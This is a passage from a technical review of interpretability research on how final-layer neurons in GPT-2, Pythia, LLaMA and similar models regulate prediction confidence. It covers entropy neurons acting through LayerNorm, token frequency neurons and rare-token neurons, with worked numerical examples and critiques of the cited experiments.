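Most of the detailed evidence for this mechanism comes from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In each they found a group of final-layer neurons that write mostly into the effective null space. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet and colleagues added Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-1.4B. The newest of these models, Llama-3-8B, was released in April 2024, and there seems to be no comparable test on an architecture from 2025 or 2026.

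### How much of the effect runs through LayerNorm

The neurons look alike in their weights, but they don't all depend on LayerNorm to the same degree. Stolfo and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's effect on the loss that disappears when they hold the divisor fixed:

| Model | Parameters | Final normalisation | Share through normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | LayerNorm | about 80% |
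| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7 billion | RMSNorm | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 0.4 and 1 billion | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 2.5 billion | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, these neurons act largely by moving logits directly, as ordinary final-layer neurons do. Neither model size nor normalisation type explains the difference between models. The smallest and largest models in the table both have high shares, and both groups include models with LayerNorm and models with RMSNorm.

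The formula compares absolute changes in loss, so the figure is not strictly a share. If a neuron's direct effect raises the loss on some token by 0.06 nats and the rescaling lowers it by 0.04, the total effect is 0.02 and the formula gives −2. Some of the gap between model families could therefore come from direct and indirect effects partly cancelling in Pythia and Gemma, rather than from a weaker effect through LayerNorm.

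LayerNorm can account for 80 percent of a neuron's effect on the loss even when the total effect is only a ten-thousandth of a nat. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the entropy neurons had less effect in larger GPT-2 models, and dramatically less in the largest ones. They suggest that the null space may be less well defined there, because the singular values of the unembedding matrix fall off more gradually in larger models. If the same held in other model families, entropy neurons would play only a minor part in regulating large models' confidence, but four sizes of a single model from 2019 are too little evidence to show that.

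### Dropout and the size of the null space

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings cause the differences between families, and they examined one possible cause, dropout. A network trained with dropout on the residual stream benefits from storing the same information in several entries, because losing one then does little harm.

Redundancy of this kind can produce a null space. For example, two entries of the residual stream might carry the same signal, and the unembedding matrix might weight them equally for every token. A vector that adds 1 to one entry and subtracts 1 from the other would then change no logit, because its two contributions cancel.

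To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared two versions of Pythia-160M that were identical except that one had dropout on the residual stream. As predicted, the version with dropout had generally lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the difference was largest for the ten or so smallest.

The comparison measures the unembedding matrix, not the neurons. A larger null space gives entropy neurons more room to write, but doesn't imply that more neurons write there or that their effects are stronger. Comparing one model of each kind also can't separate the effect of dropout from ordinary variation between training runs. The pattern across model families is mixed. GPT-2 was trained with dropout and the standard Pythia models without it, which fits their shares of 80 and 30–40 percent. But LLaMA2 7B has a share as high as GPT-2 Small's, and Meta's published training recipe for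 LLaMA2 doesn't mention dropout. So dropout may encourage entropy neurons, but it probably isn't necessary for them. A better test would train several seeds with and without dropout, ablate the neurons that write most into each null space, and compare the changes in entropy.

### Small weights in Llama-3-8B

Researchers first identified entropy neurons by two features, one of which was large output weights. In Llama-3-8B, however, the final-layer neurons with the least effect on the logits and the largest null-space fractions have smaller output weights than the layer's other neurons. Tighidet and colleagues therefore dropped weight size as a criterion and selected neurons only by low LogitVar and high $\rho$. They found 10 such neurons in Llama-3-8B and between 6 and 14 in each of the other models, which was at most 0.2 percent of the last layer.

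A neuron with small output weights can still have a large effect if its activation is large, because the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream is its activation times the length of $w_{\text{out}}$. In gated models such as Llama-3-8B, the division between activation and output weights is arbitrary. The activation is proportional to $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$, so doubling $w_{\text{in}}$ and halving $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged. A fairer criterion for these models would be the length of $w_{\text{out}}$ times the standard deviation of the activation on real text, compared with the usual length of the residual stream.

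Still, dropping the criterion gives up the argument from weight decay, an early reason to think that GPT-2's entropy neurons do something useful. A neuron with small weights that point into the null space might be idle. The Llama-3-8B neurons apparently aren't, because mean-ablating them changed whether the model answered from memory or from its prompt more often than ablating almost any random set of the same size. But that test measured changes in answers, not entropy or the role of RMSNorm, so it hasn't yet been shown that these neurons share the function of GPT-2's as well as their geometry. Until someone repeats the fixed-divisor experiment on them, "candidate entropy neurons" would be a more accurate name.

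Studies also differ in where they draw the boundary of the null space. For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues used the 12 directions below the sharp drop in singular values, whereas Tighidet and colleagues used 40. A random direction has a $\rho$ of about 0.13 under the narrower definition and 0.23 under the wider one, so values of $\rho$ from the two studies are not comparable. In the four other models Tighidet and colleagues studied, the null space is always 2.34 percent of the residual stream's dimensions, so they probably did not place each boundary at a drop in that model's singular values.

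*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses another rule to identify entropy neurons. It takes the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest weights, then picks the ten with the lowest LogitVar. This rule yields ten neurons even in a model with no distinct group of entropy neurons, and it would probably miss those of Llama-3-8B. The study found that base models and their post-trained versions (after instruction tuning and similar steps) have mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight statistics. It concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. This follows only if neurons with similar weights have similar effects, which an experiment on GPT-2 gives reason to doubt.

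### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a linear step. It keeps LayerNorm's centring and its learned scales and shifts, but divides every vector by the same constant, the average standard deviation over a batch of text. A neuron can therefore no longer change the divisor.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damages the model irreparably, so the researchers replaced them one by one while fine-tuning on OpenWebText. In GPT-2 Medium, they replaced the LayerNorm before the first MLP layer at step 20 and moved to the next MLP layer every two steps. They replaced the attention layers' LayerNorms next, and the final LayerNorm at step 188. Fine-tuning continued to step 500. An extra loss term kept the standard deviations at different positions similar. As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place and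 without the extra term.

On a filtered version of the Pile, the models had these losses in nats per token:

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Cost relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

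A loss increase of 0.063 means the model gives the correct token about 6 percent less probability on geometric average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. In 2025 the researchers concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the narrower claim that these models do not need it at inference to perform comparably. This fits the evidence better, since the experiment covers only GPT-2 and every model had LayerNorm throughout its original training.

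The filtering hides a severe failure in GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130 nats, entirely because of three sequences out of 10,000. The predictions failed around characters such as tabs and form feeds, which the fine-tuning text lacked, and the loss on single tokens reached as much as 5 million nats. LayerNorm prevents such errors by fixing the length of the residual stream vector before the learned scales apply, which limits the size of every logit. Without it, the logits can keep growing as the vector gets longer.

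### What happens to the entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by ranking the final-layer neurons by weight size divided by LogitVar. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. The researchers then mean-ablated each of the three on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. This changed the loss in the original model, most of all for neuron 3144, but not in the model without LayerNorm.

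The result follows almost entirely from algebra, because a vector in the null space cannot affect the logits once the last step is linear. It does confirm that these neurons have no other important route to the output. It is less surprising that their large weights survived given that only 312 steps of fine-tuning remained after the final LayerNorm was removed. At the researchers' learning rate and decay setting, standard weight decay would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.2 percent in that time.

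Ablating all three neurons together in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by just over 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent, as expected of neurons that regulate confidence. In the model without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither the entropy nor the loss. Baroni and colleagues report the opposite effect in GPT-2 XL, with confidence increasing "rather than decreas[ing]", but their sentence probably has the direction reversed, because the fall in entropy in the smaller models also means that confidence increased.

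In the control, ordinary fine-tuning left the three neurons recognisable by their weights and kept LayerNorm in place, yet ablating the neurons had much less effect than in the original model. The researchers say they do not have a good explanation. They suspect their training settings, and part of the reason may be that fine-tuning slightly shrank the null space of the smaller GPT-2 models. The result undermines the inference in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, because it shows that a few hundred steps of training can weaken entropy neurons without visibly changing the weight statistics that identify them. Post-training might do the same. Ablating the neurons in a model before and after post-training would settle the question.

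### Why the models without LayerNorm are overconfident

Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium more confident overall. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error rose to 0.034 from what was almost certainly 0.019. The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, and the paper gives a similar error of 0.022 for GPT-2 XL.

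The loss of entropy neurons seems to explain only part of the model's overconfidence. Losing the three strongest would lower entropy by about 0.09 nats (three percent of 2.86), roughly a quarter of the 0.33 fall. Weaker entropy neurons might add something. There is also no general reason why a constant divisor should make a model more confident on average, since it sharpens predictions that previously had an above-average divisor and flattens those that had a below-average one.

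The fall from 2.86 to 2.53 also compares the altered model with the original and not with the fine-tuned control, so some of it may come from fine-tuning. The results for GPT-2 XL on 1,000 sequences show how much this can matter:

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
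| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its average loss would equal its average entropy, so a loss higher than the entropy is a sign of overconfidence. By this measure, nearly all of the increase in overconfidence in GPT-2 XL, 0.036 of 0.041 nats, already appears in the control. Expected calibration error, however, rises only when LayerNorm is removed. The change is small by either measure, and the control is the most confident of the three models.

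Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control version of GPT-2 Small to see whether it would then behave like the version without LayerNorm. The two models' entropies matched at about 2.785 nats, but the loss was still about 0.06 higher without LayerNorm. So disabling these neurons can reproduce the average confidence of the model without LayerNorm, but not how badly that confidence is misplaced. The researchers conclude that the overconfidence has other causes too.

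One proposed explanation for the rise in confidence without LayerNorm is that attention and MLP layers now receive inputs of widely varying length, which may impair whatever those layers contribute to judging uncertainty. Removing LayerNorm also changed other parts of the network. In GPT-2 models with LayerNorm, the vector at the first token grows to several times the length of the others, and removing LayerNorm eliminated this difference. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of attention heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token fell from 55 to 45 percent. Because so much else changed, no one can attribute the rise in confidence to a handful of final-layer neurons.

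In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) describe another possible cause. With a final LayerNorm, lengthening the last residual stream vector leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss gradient does not push its length up. Without one, the logits grow with the vector. In a three-token example where the correct token has a logit of 4 and the others have 2 and 0, doubling the vector's length gives 8, 4 and 0 and cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 nats. They prove that whenever the correct token has the highest logit, a small training step on that token increases the vector's length, and they call the resulting growth "logit chasing". In small models trained on simple children's stories, removing the final normalisation made the logits grow rapidly. An extra loss term that tied the vector's length to a fixed target largely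 prevented this growth.

The extra term that Baroni and colleagues used would not have the same effect, because it penalises differences in length between positions, measured against the current average, so all the vectors could grow together without a penalty. Logit chasing is therefore a plausible contributor to the overconfidence, but its effect should be limited. Longer vectors reduce the loss when the model's top token is right and increase it when that token is wrong, and on text like the training data these effects should balance near the calibrated level. They may not balance on different text, and Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenWebText but ran these tests on the Pile. Measuring calibration on held-out OpenWebText as well, and repeating the LayerNorm removal with a fixed target length, would show how much each factor matters. Baroni and colleagues' 2026 conference slides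 still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

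## Token frequency neurons: moving predictions toward or away from common words

Entropy neurons adjust confidence through LayerNorm's divisor. Stolfo and colleagues also found final-layer neurons that adjust it by changing the logits directly. They call these token frequency neurons because each one raises or lowers every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. When such a neuron fires, it shifts the prediction toward or away from common words.

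### Token frequency as a fallback

A model that can't tell what comes next does much better by falling back on how often each token occurs than by giving every token the same probability. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most common tokens make up about 25 percent of its corpus. Equal probabilities over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give those ten a combined 0.02 percent.

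The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much better. For token frequencies $f$ and model probabilities $q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,q)=\sum_k f_k\log\frac{f_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a model ignored the context and always predicted $q$, its average loss would be the entropy of $f$ plus this divergence. The entropy of $f$ depends only on the text, so the best prediction without any context is $f$ itself. In a language with three tokens that make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of all text, always predicting these frequencies gives an average loss of 0.36 nats per token. Predicting equal probabilities gives 1.10 nats, and the difference of 0.74 is the KL divergence.

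Language models seem to use this fallback before they have processed the context. When *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* converts the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B into a prediction after the first layer, the top token is one of the ten most common more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the model's final predictions. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) found that training is more efficient when the constant added to each token's logit starts at the token's log frequency, so that the model has the frequencies from the beginning.

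Stolfo and colleagues checked whether Pythia 410M's final predictions fall back on token frequencies when the model is uncertain, using the frequencies in its public training text, the Pile. Over 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to have a smaller KL divergence from the Pile's token frequencies. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a confident prediction gives almost no probability to most of the common tokens and so must be far from their frequencies. The uncertain predictions are more informative, because Pythia 410M tends to spread its probability closer to the Pile's token frequencies when it could instead spread it evenly or over a group of rare words.

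### The frequency direction

To find neurons that move predictions along this path, Stolfo and colleagues defined a frequency direction. It has one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the token's log frequency minus the average log frequency:

$$v_k=\log f_k-\frac1V\sum_j\log f_j.$$

With frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the direction is (2.27, −0.04, −2.23). Adding it to three equal logits reproduces the frequencies exactly, because softmax undoes the logarithm and ignores the subtracted average. Other multiples of the direction have these effects:

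| Multiple of $v$ added to equal logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.703, 0.222, 0.074 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.968, 0.031, 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The researchers then mean-ablated each final-layer neuron, which changes the logits from $l$ to $l^{-i}$. To separate the part of the neuron's effect that runs along $v$, they put that part back:

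$$\tilde l^{-i}=l^{-i}+\frac{(l-l^{-i})\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

The adjusted logits have the same component along $v$ as before the ablation, while their other components stay as the ablation left them. As in the LayerNorm experiment, the share of the effect mediated by the frequency direction is one minus the ratio of the direct effect on the loss (with the adjustment) to the total effect (without it). The share is 1 for a neuron that only adds multiples of $v$ to the logits, because the adjustment undoes the ablation completely, and 0 for a neuron whose effect on the logits is perpendicular to $v$, because the adjustment changes nothing.

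Real neurons can't reach a share of exactly 1, since a neuron in Pythia 410M has only 1,024 output weights to set about 50,000 logits. The direction $v$ also gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, so tens of thousands of rare tokens largely determine a neuron's component along it. A positive share does not rule out an entropy neuron, because dividing all logits by a temperature also shrinks their component along $v$.

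### Results in three models

Stolfo and colleagues found final-layer neurons in Pythia 410M that affect the loss in large part by changing the logits along the frequency direction $v$. Ablating them changed the KL divergence from the token frequencies about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. For the five neurons the researchers examined more closely, restoring the logits along $v$ to their original values substantially reduced the neurons' effect on the loss.

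Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small also have token frequency neurons, with mediated shares of about 0.6, so even in the clearest cases about 40 percent of the effect remains when the frequency direction is held fixed. In Pythia 1B, these neurons' influence on the KL divergence was again comparable to that of entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a significantly larger influence, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that they may matter more than token frequency neurons for regulating that model's output.

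Some neurons in these two models have strongly negative shares, because ablating them changes the loss more when the component along $v$ is put back. Their effect along the frequency direction partly cancels their other effects.

Another reason the result for GPT-2 Small is less certain is that OpenAI never released the model's training text. The researchers instead estimated token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of that text. This sample gives poor estimates for the rarest tokens, which have as much weight in $v$ as the common tokens it estimates well.

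### Why a neuron may need to suppress common words

When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M (neuron 417 in layer 23, the last) fires more strongly, entropy rises and the prediction moves closer to the token frequencies. This is puzzling because the neuron's output weights point against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common words and promotes rare ones.

The bottom row of the table shows how this can happen. A model that has added 1.5 times the frequency direction $v$ gives the most common token a probability of 0.968 instead of 0.90. Subtracting half of $v$ returns the prediction to the true frequencies, which lowers the KL divergence from 0.05 to 0 and raises the entropy from 0.15 to 0.36 nats. Subtracting more would raise the entropy further but move the prediction away from the true frequencies again.

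Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is biased on average to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. This is a stronger claim than the negative sign requires. Adding a small multiple of $v$ changes the divergence at the rate

$$\sum_k q_k v_k-\sum_k f_k v_k,$$

so subtracting $v$ reduces the divergence whenever the model expects a more common token than the corpus supplies on average. That is true of many individual contexts in any good model. After "one of", for instance, it should give "the" far more than its overall share. The neuron only has to act mainly in such contexts.

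Averaged across all contexts, a calibrated model's predictions should match the token frequencies of the text it reads, and GPT-2's nearly do. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) averaged the predictions of all four GPT-2 sizes over text like their training data and found a KL divergence of only 0.14 from the corpus frequencies. Two choices in Stolfo and colleagues' plot for neuron 23.417 could make the model appear to overpredict common words. The plot covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly, which are probably mostly common words because those are easier to predict. The reference frequencies also come from the Pile, which contains much code and scientific writing, while the test passages are web pages. Repeating the plot for all tokens, with frequencies from the same web pages, would show whether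 the bias is general.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) report in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* that Pythia-12B overpredicts common words. But they counted how often each token was the model's top prediction, which exaggerates the overprediction. For example, if a model correctly gave "the" a probability of 0.4 in every context and gave no other token more than 0.1, "the" would be its top prediction every time but the actual next token only 40% of the time.

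### How the direct route differs from LayerNorm

An entropy neuron makes the model less confident in whichever token it favours, whereas a token frequency neuron's effect on confidence depends on whether that token is common. Suppose the context makes the rarest of the three tokens the most likely, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Adding half of $v$ changes these to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.59 and raises the entropy from 0.39 to 0.90 nats. If the model had favoured the most common token, the same addition would have made it more confident.

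Doubling the temperature, as an entropy neuron might, raises the entropy by a similar amount, to 0.85 nats. The two less likely tokens get probabilities of 0.16 each, and the third remains the most likely at 0.68. No temperature can change that order, but adding all of $v$ does, giving 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. Token frequency neurons are therefore less suited to changing confidence while preserving the answer. They are also easier to detect, since direct logit attribution measures their effect. Because they do not need a variable divisor, they should still work in the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm.

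In GPT-2, the constant $b$ that LayerNorm's learned shift adds to the logits probably connects the two routes. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between $b$ and token frequency in GPT-2 Small. As the temperature rises, the contextual part of the logits shrinks and $b$ remains, so the prediction moves toward common words instead of toward equal probabilities. This could explain why entropy neurons influence the KL divergence so much in GPT-2 Small.

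If this explanation is right, the influence should be weaker in larger GPT-2 models, where $b$ does less. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the learned shift, the divergence between the average prediction and the corpus frequencies rose from 0.14 to these values:

| GPT-2 model | KL divergence without the learned shift |
|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.17 |

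Token frequency neurons may also be less needed in GPT-2 Small, where a constant already supplies the frequencies. But a neuron can vary the amount with the context, which the constant can't do.

### A constant push toward common words

Larger models also have a nearly constant push toward common words. Macocco and colleagues studied eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and looked for dimensions of the last residual stream vector that have extreme values on most inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of these outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and increased the number of different tokens it predicted over 50,000 passages from 7,504 to 11,116. With only those 36 dimensions left, it predicted "the" 15,272 times.

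The outlier dimensions favoured "the" even when the model correctly predicted another word. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", for example, they still added about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other dimensions added more to the logit of "States". Five of the eight models showed this pattern clearly. The exceptions were OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B.

The experiments on token frequency neurons used mean ablation, so they would have missed a constant push. The two findings may still describe parts of one mechanism. If some dimensions always favour common words, other parts of the network must counteract that push when it is too strong, and a neuron with the same negative sign as neuron 23.417 would do so. In Pythia-12B, the largest entries in the main output directions of the last MLP layer often fall on outlier dimensions, which suggests that final-layer neurons contribute to them.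 Macocco and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a group of five neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer that fire together when the model's prediction is uncertain and push the prediction toward "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. On those tokens they supply 54 percent of the length of the layer's output, yet setting all five to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only 0.2 percent. Two of the five, 2123 and 2910, are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Balogh places two more of the six, 584 and 2378, in a second group that suppresses wrong candidates.

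Balogh does not consider LayerNorm's divisor, which could also explain the first group's effect. As entropy neurons, 2123 and 2910 could raise the temperature and let the constant $b$ pull the prediction toward common words, even if their direct push toward those words were tiny. Ablating the group while holding the divisor fixed would show how much of the push is direct.

### Rare-token neurons

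In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) mean-ablated final-layer neurons and ranked them by how much the loss changed on English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. Over most of the upper ranks, influence fell with rank along a power law. The few neurons at the top, 1.7 percent in the case the researchers plot, had more influence than that law predicts, and the researchers call them rare-token neurons. Some raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it.

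*Distributed Specialization* (2025), a follow-up by the same three authors, defined rare tokens more strictly, as the bottom 15 percent after excluding the very rarest. In GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, it found that the top group contained about 1 percent of neurons and that common tokens had no such group. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) counts only 15 to 20 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M, less than half a percent of the layer, so the size of the group evidently depends on the definitions.

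The evidence that these neurons work together varies by model. In Pythia-410M, the average correlation between activations was 0.036 among neurons that promote rare tokens and 0.052 among neurons that suppress them, compared with 0.007 among random neurons. In GPT-2 Small, the corresponding averages were nearly identical, at 0.017, 0.019 and 0.017.

Nobody has shown that rare-token neurons and token frequency neurons are the same. Liu and co-authors selected neurons by their effect on the loss and did not test whether this effect runs along the frequency direction. A neuron that promotes a few dozen rare medical terms could count as a rare-token neuron without shifting the rest of the vocabulary.

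Entropy neurons could also qualify, because changing the temperature affects the loss most when the correct token had a low probability. In this text's first example, with "mat", "sofa" and "roof", dividing the logits by 3 raises the loss by 0.36 nats if "mat" is correct but lowers it by 3.6 nats if "roof" is. Rare tokens usually have low probabilities, so ranking neurons by their influence on rare tokens should favour those that change the temperature. This could produce a highly influential group even if no neuron were specialised for rare tokens.

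Both research groups studied the last layer of Pythia 410M, so comparing their lists of neurons would settle much of this. Neuron 23.417 is an obvious one to look for because it promotes rare tokens. The neurons that appear only on Liu's list could be ablated again, first with the frequency component put back and then with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. This would show whether they act through the frequency component or LayerNorm, or instead promote particular rare words.

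## What confidence neurons do on ordinary text, repetition and conflicting facts

Most experiments described so far averaged a neuron's effect over thousands of tokens, so they don't show which predictions the neuron improves and which it makes worse. Stolfo and colleagues also looked at single predictions, using one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer).

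### Hedging on ordinary text

The researchers clipped this neuron instead of mean-ablating it. They reset its activation to its average whenever it rose above that average, and left lower activations unchanged.

Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted correctly, but raised it by much more on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. Strong firing therefore raises the loss slightly when the model is right and prevents some very large losses when it is wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging. In one passage of web text, for example, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", but a different token follows. The neuron fires at that point and reduces the spike in the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, has the same pattern of small increases in loss and larger reductions.

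The increases and decreases in loss are so unequal because, as in the example with "mat" and "roof", a higher temperature changes the loss most when the correct token had a low probability. Suppose a model gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 99 percent, and an entropy neuron raises the temperature to 1.5, which lowers that probability to 95.5 percent. If the favoured token is correct, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05 nats. If the other token is correct, the loss falls from 4.61 to 3.11 nats. The flatter prediction therefore has a lower average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 2.3 percent of the time.

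However, any neuron that raises the temperature would produce this pattern, even if it fired at random. For logits $z$, probabilities $p$ and a correct token $k$, the loss changes with the temperature at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial T}\bigg|_{T=1}=z_k-\sum_j p_j z_j.$$

A small rise in temperature therefore lowers the loss exactly when the correct token's logit is below the probability-weighted average of the logits. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, that average is 3.70, so the rise increases the loss if the first token is correct and lowers it if either of the others is.

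The plot of gains and losses therefore confirms that 11.2378 acts like a temperature, but doesn't establish that it fires where the model is overconfident. One could test this by collecting predictions that have the same confidence once the neuron is clipped, and checking whether the model is wrong more often where the neuron had been firing strongly. The "Mes" example is consistent with the neuron firing where the model is overconfident, but it is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration. The overall benefit may also be small, since the ablations by Baroni and colleagues barely changed GPT-2 Medium's average loss.

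### Repeated passages

Repetition is a useful test because it makes a model confident in a predictable way. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes the token that followed it more likely. If "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Mr." again, the head attends to "Smith" and raises its probability.

Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from web text and followed each with an exact copy. On the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons they tracked (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) also changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons had some of the largest activation changes in the last layer.

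The researchers then clipped each neuron on the second copy to its average on the first copy. Clipping 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been keeping the model much less confident than it would otherwise have been. The percentage is large partly because the entropy on the second copy is already low. If it were 0.5 nats, a 70 percent fall would be equivalent to going from 1.6 equally likely tokens to 1.2.

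Clipping neuron 584 or 2123 instead increased the entropy slightly, so these two neurons make the model more confident on repeated text. They may be writing in the opposite direction to a null-space component that 11.2378 adds, which could be tested by comparing the directions of the three neurons' output weights.

In an exact copy, the next token always matches the original, so flattening the prediction can only make it worse when the model already favours the copied token. Any benefit has to come from ordinary text, where a repetition can end at any point. Stolfo and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 natural passages that repeat a run of six tokens. Clipping neuron 11.2378 to its average activation on random text reduced the entropy by up to 20 percent. The smaller effect is unsurprising, because most of the entropy neurons fire more strongly as a repetition continues, and six tokens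 is a short repetition.

Neuron 11.2870 instead fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repetition and then declines, and clipping it also makes the model more confident. This timing could be useful because a short match is weak evidence that the repetition will continue. After "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." might introduce someone else, but after fifty matching tokens the fifty-first will probably match too.

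### Tracing the response to induction heads

To test whether induction heads activate these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues switched off the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small: L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. They did this by forcing each head to put all its attention on the first token, where inactive heads usually put it. For comparison, they did the same to six other heads in layers 5 and 6 that also attend mostly to the first token but do little induction.

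Switching off L5H1 reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off both along with L5H1 brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy. Switching off the comparison heads had little effect. Switching off L5H1 also strongly affected four of the other five entropy neurons.

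L5H1 raises the activation of one of those four neurons, 11.2870, on the first few tokens of the repetition and lowers it afterwards. Stolfo and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that L5H1 specialises in long matches. The head's output would then differ between the start of a repetition and later in it, which would allow 11.2870 to fire only at the start.

An induction head's output contains information about which token to copy, but an entropy neuron might respond only to the fact that text is repeating. To test this, the researchers replaced each head's output on the second copy with its average over all the tokens there. The average cannot indicate which token comes next, but it keeps whatever is common to all repeated text. When they replaced L5H1's output, neuron 11.2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Switching the head off had reduced it by about 5, so the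 average preserved roughly four-fifths of the head's contribution.

This is good evidence for a general signal of repetition, but the signal from these heads is not enough by itself. When Stolfo and colleagues added the same average output on the first copy, where nothing had yet repeated, the entropy neurons hardly responded. They suggest that later components might combine the induction signal with one from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and activate the entropy neurons only when both are present.

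To look for these later components, they calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer adds directly to a neuron's input, by multiplying the component's output by the neuron's input weights. They compared real repetitions with sequences in which an unrelated passage had replaced the first copy. For neuron 11.2870, the induction heads themselves contributed strongly. For the other five neurons, head L11H8 and MLP layers 8 to 10 made large contributions.

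The induction heads' direct contributions often lowered the activation of neurons that fire more during repetition, and lowered it further once the repetition began. Yet switching the heads off also lowered the activation. Some component between the heads and the neurons must therefore turn a negative direct contribution into a larger positive one. L11H8 and MLP layers 8 to 10 are plausible candidates, but the calculation only adds up contributions and does not intervene on them. Blocking the path from L5H1 through each candidate would test whether the signal passes through it.

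### Token frequency neurons on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues ran the same duplication experiment on six token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. Four of them (87, 417, 2017 and 3412) fired much more on the second copy. Clipping 87, 417 or 3412 raised entropy significantly more than clipping random neurons did, so these three neurons make the model more confident during repetition. Neuron 11.2378 has the opposite effect in GPT-2 Small.

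Neuron 23.417 is the clearest case. Clipping it on repeated text tended to raise the loss slightly on tokens the model predicted well and lower the loss by more on tokens it predicted badly. On ordinary text, the neuron flattens the model's predictions and raises the loss on correct ones.

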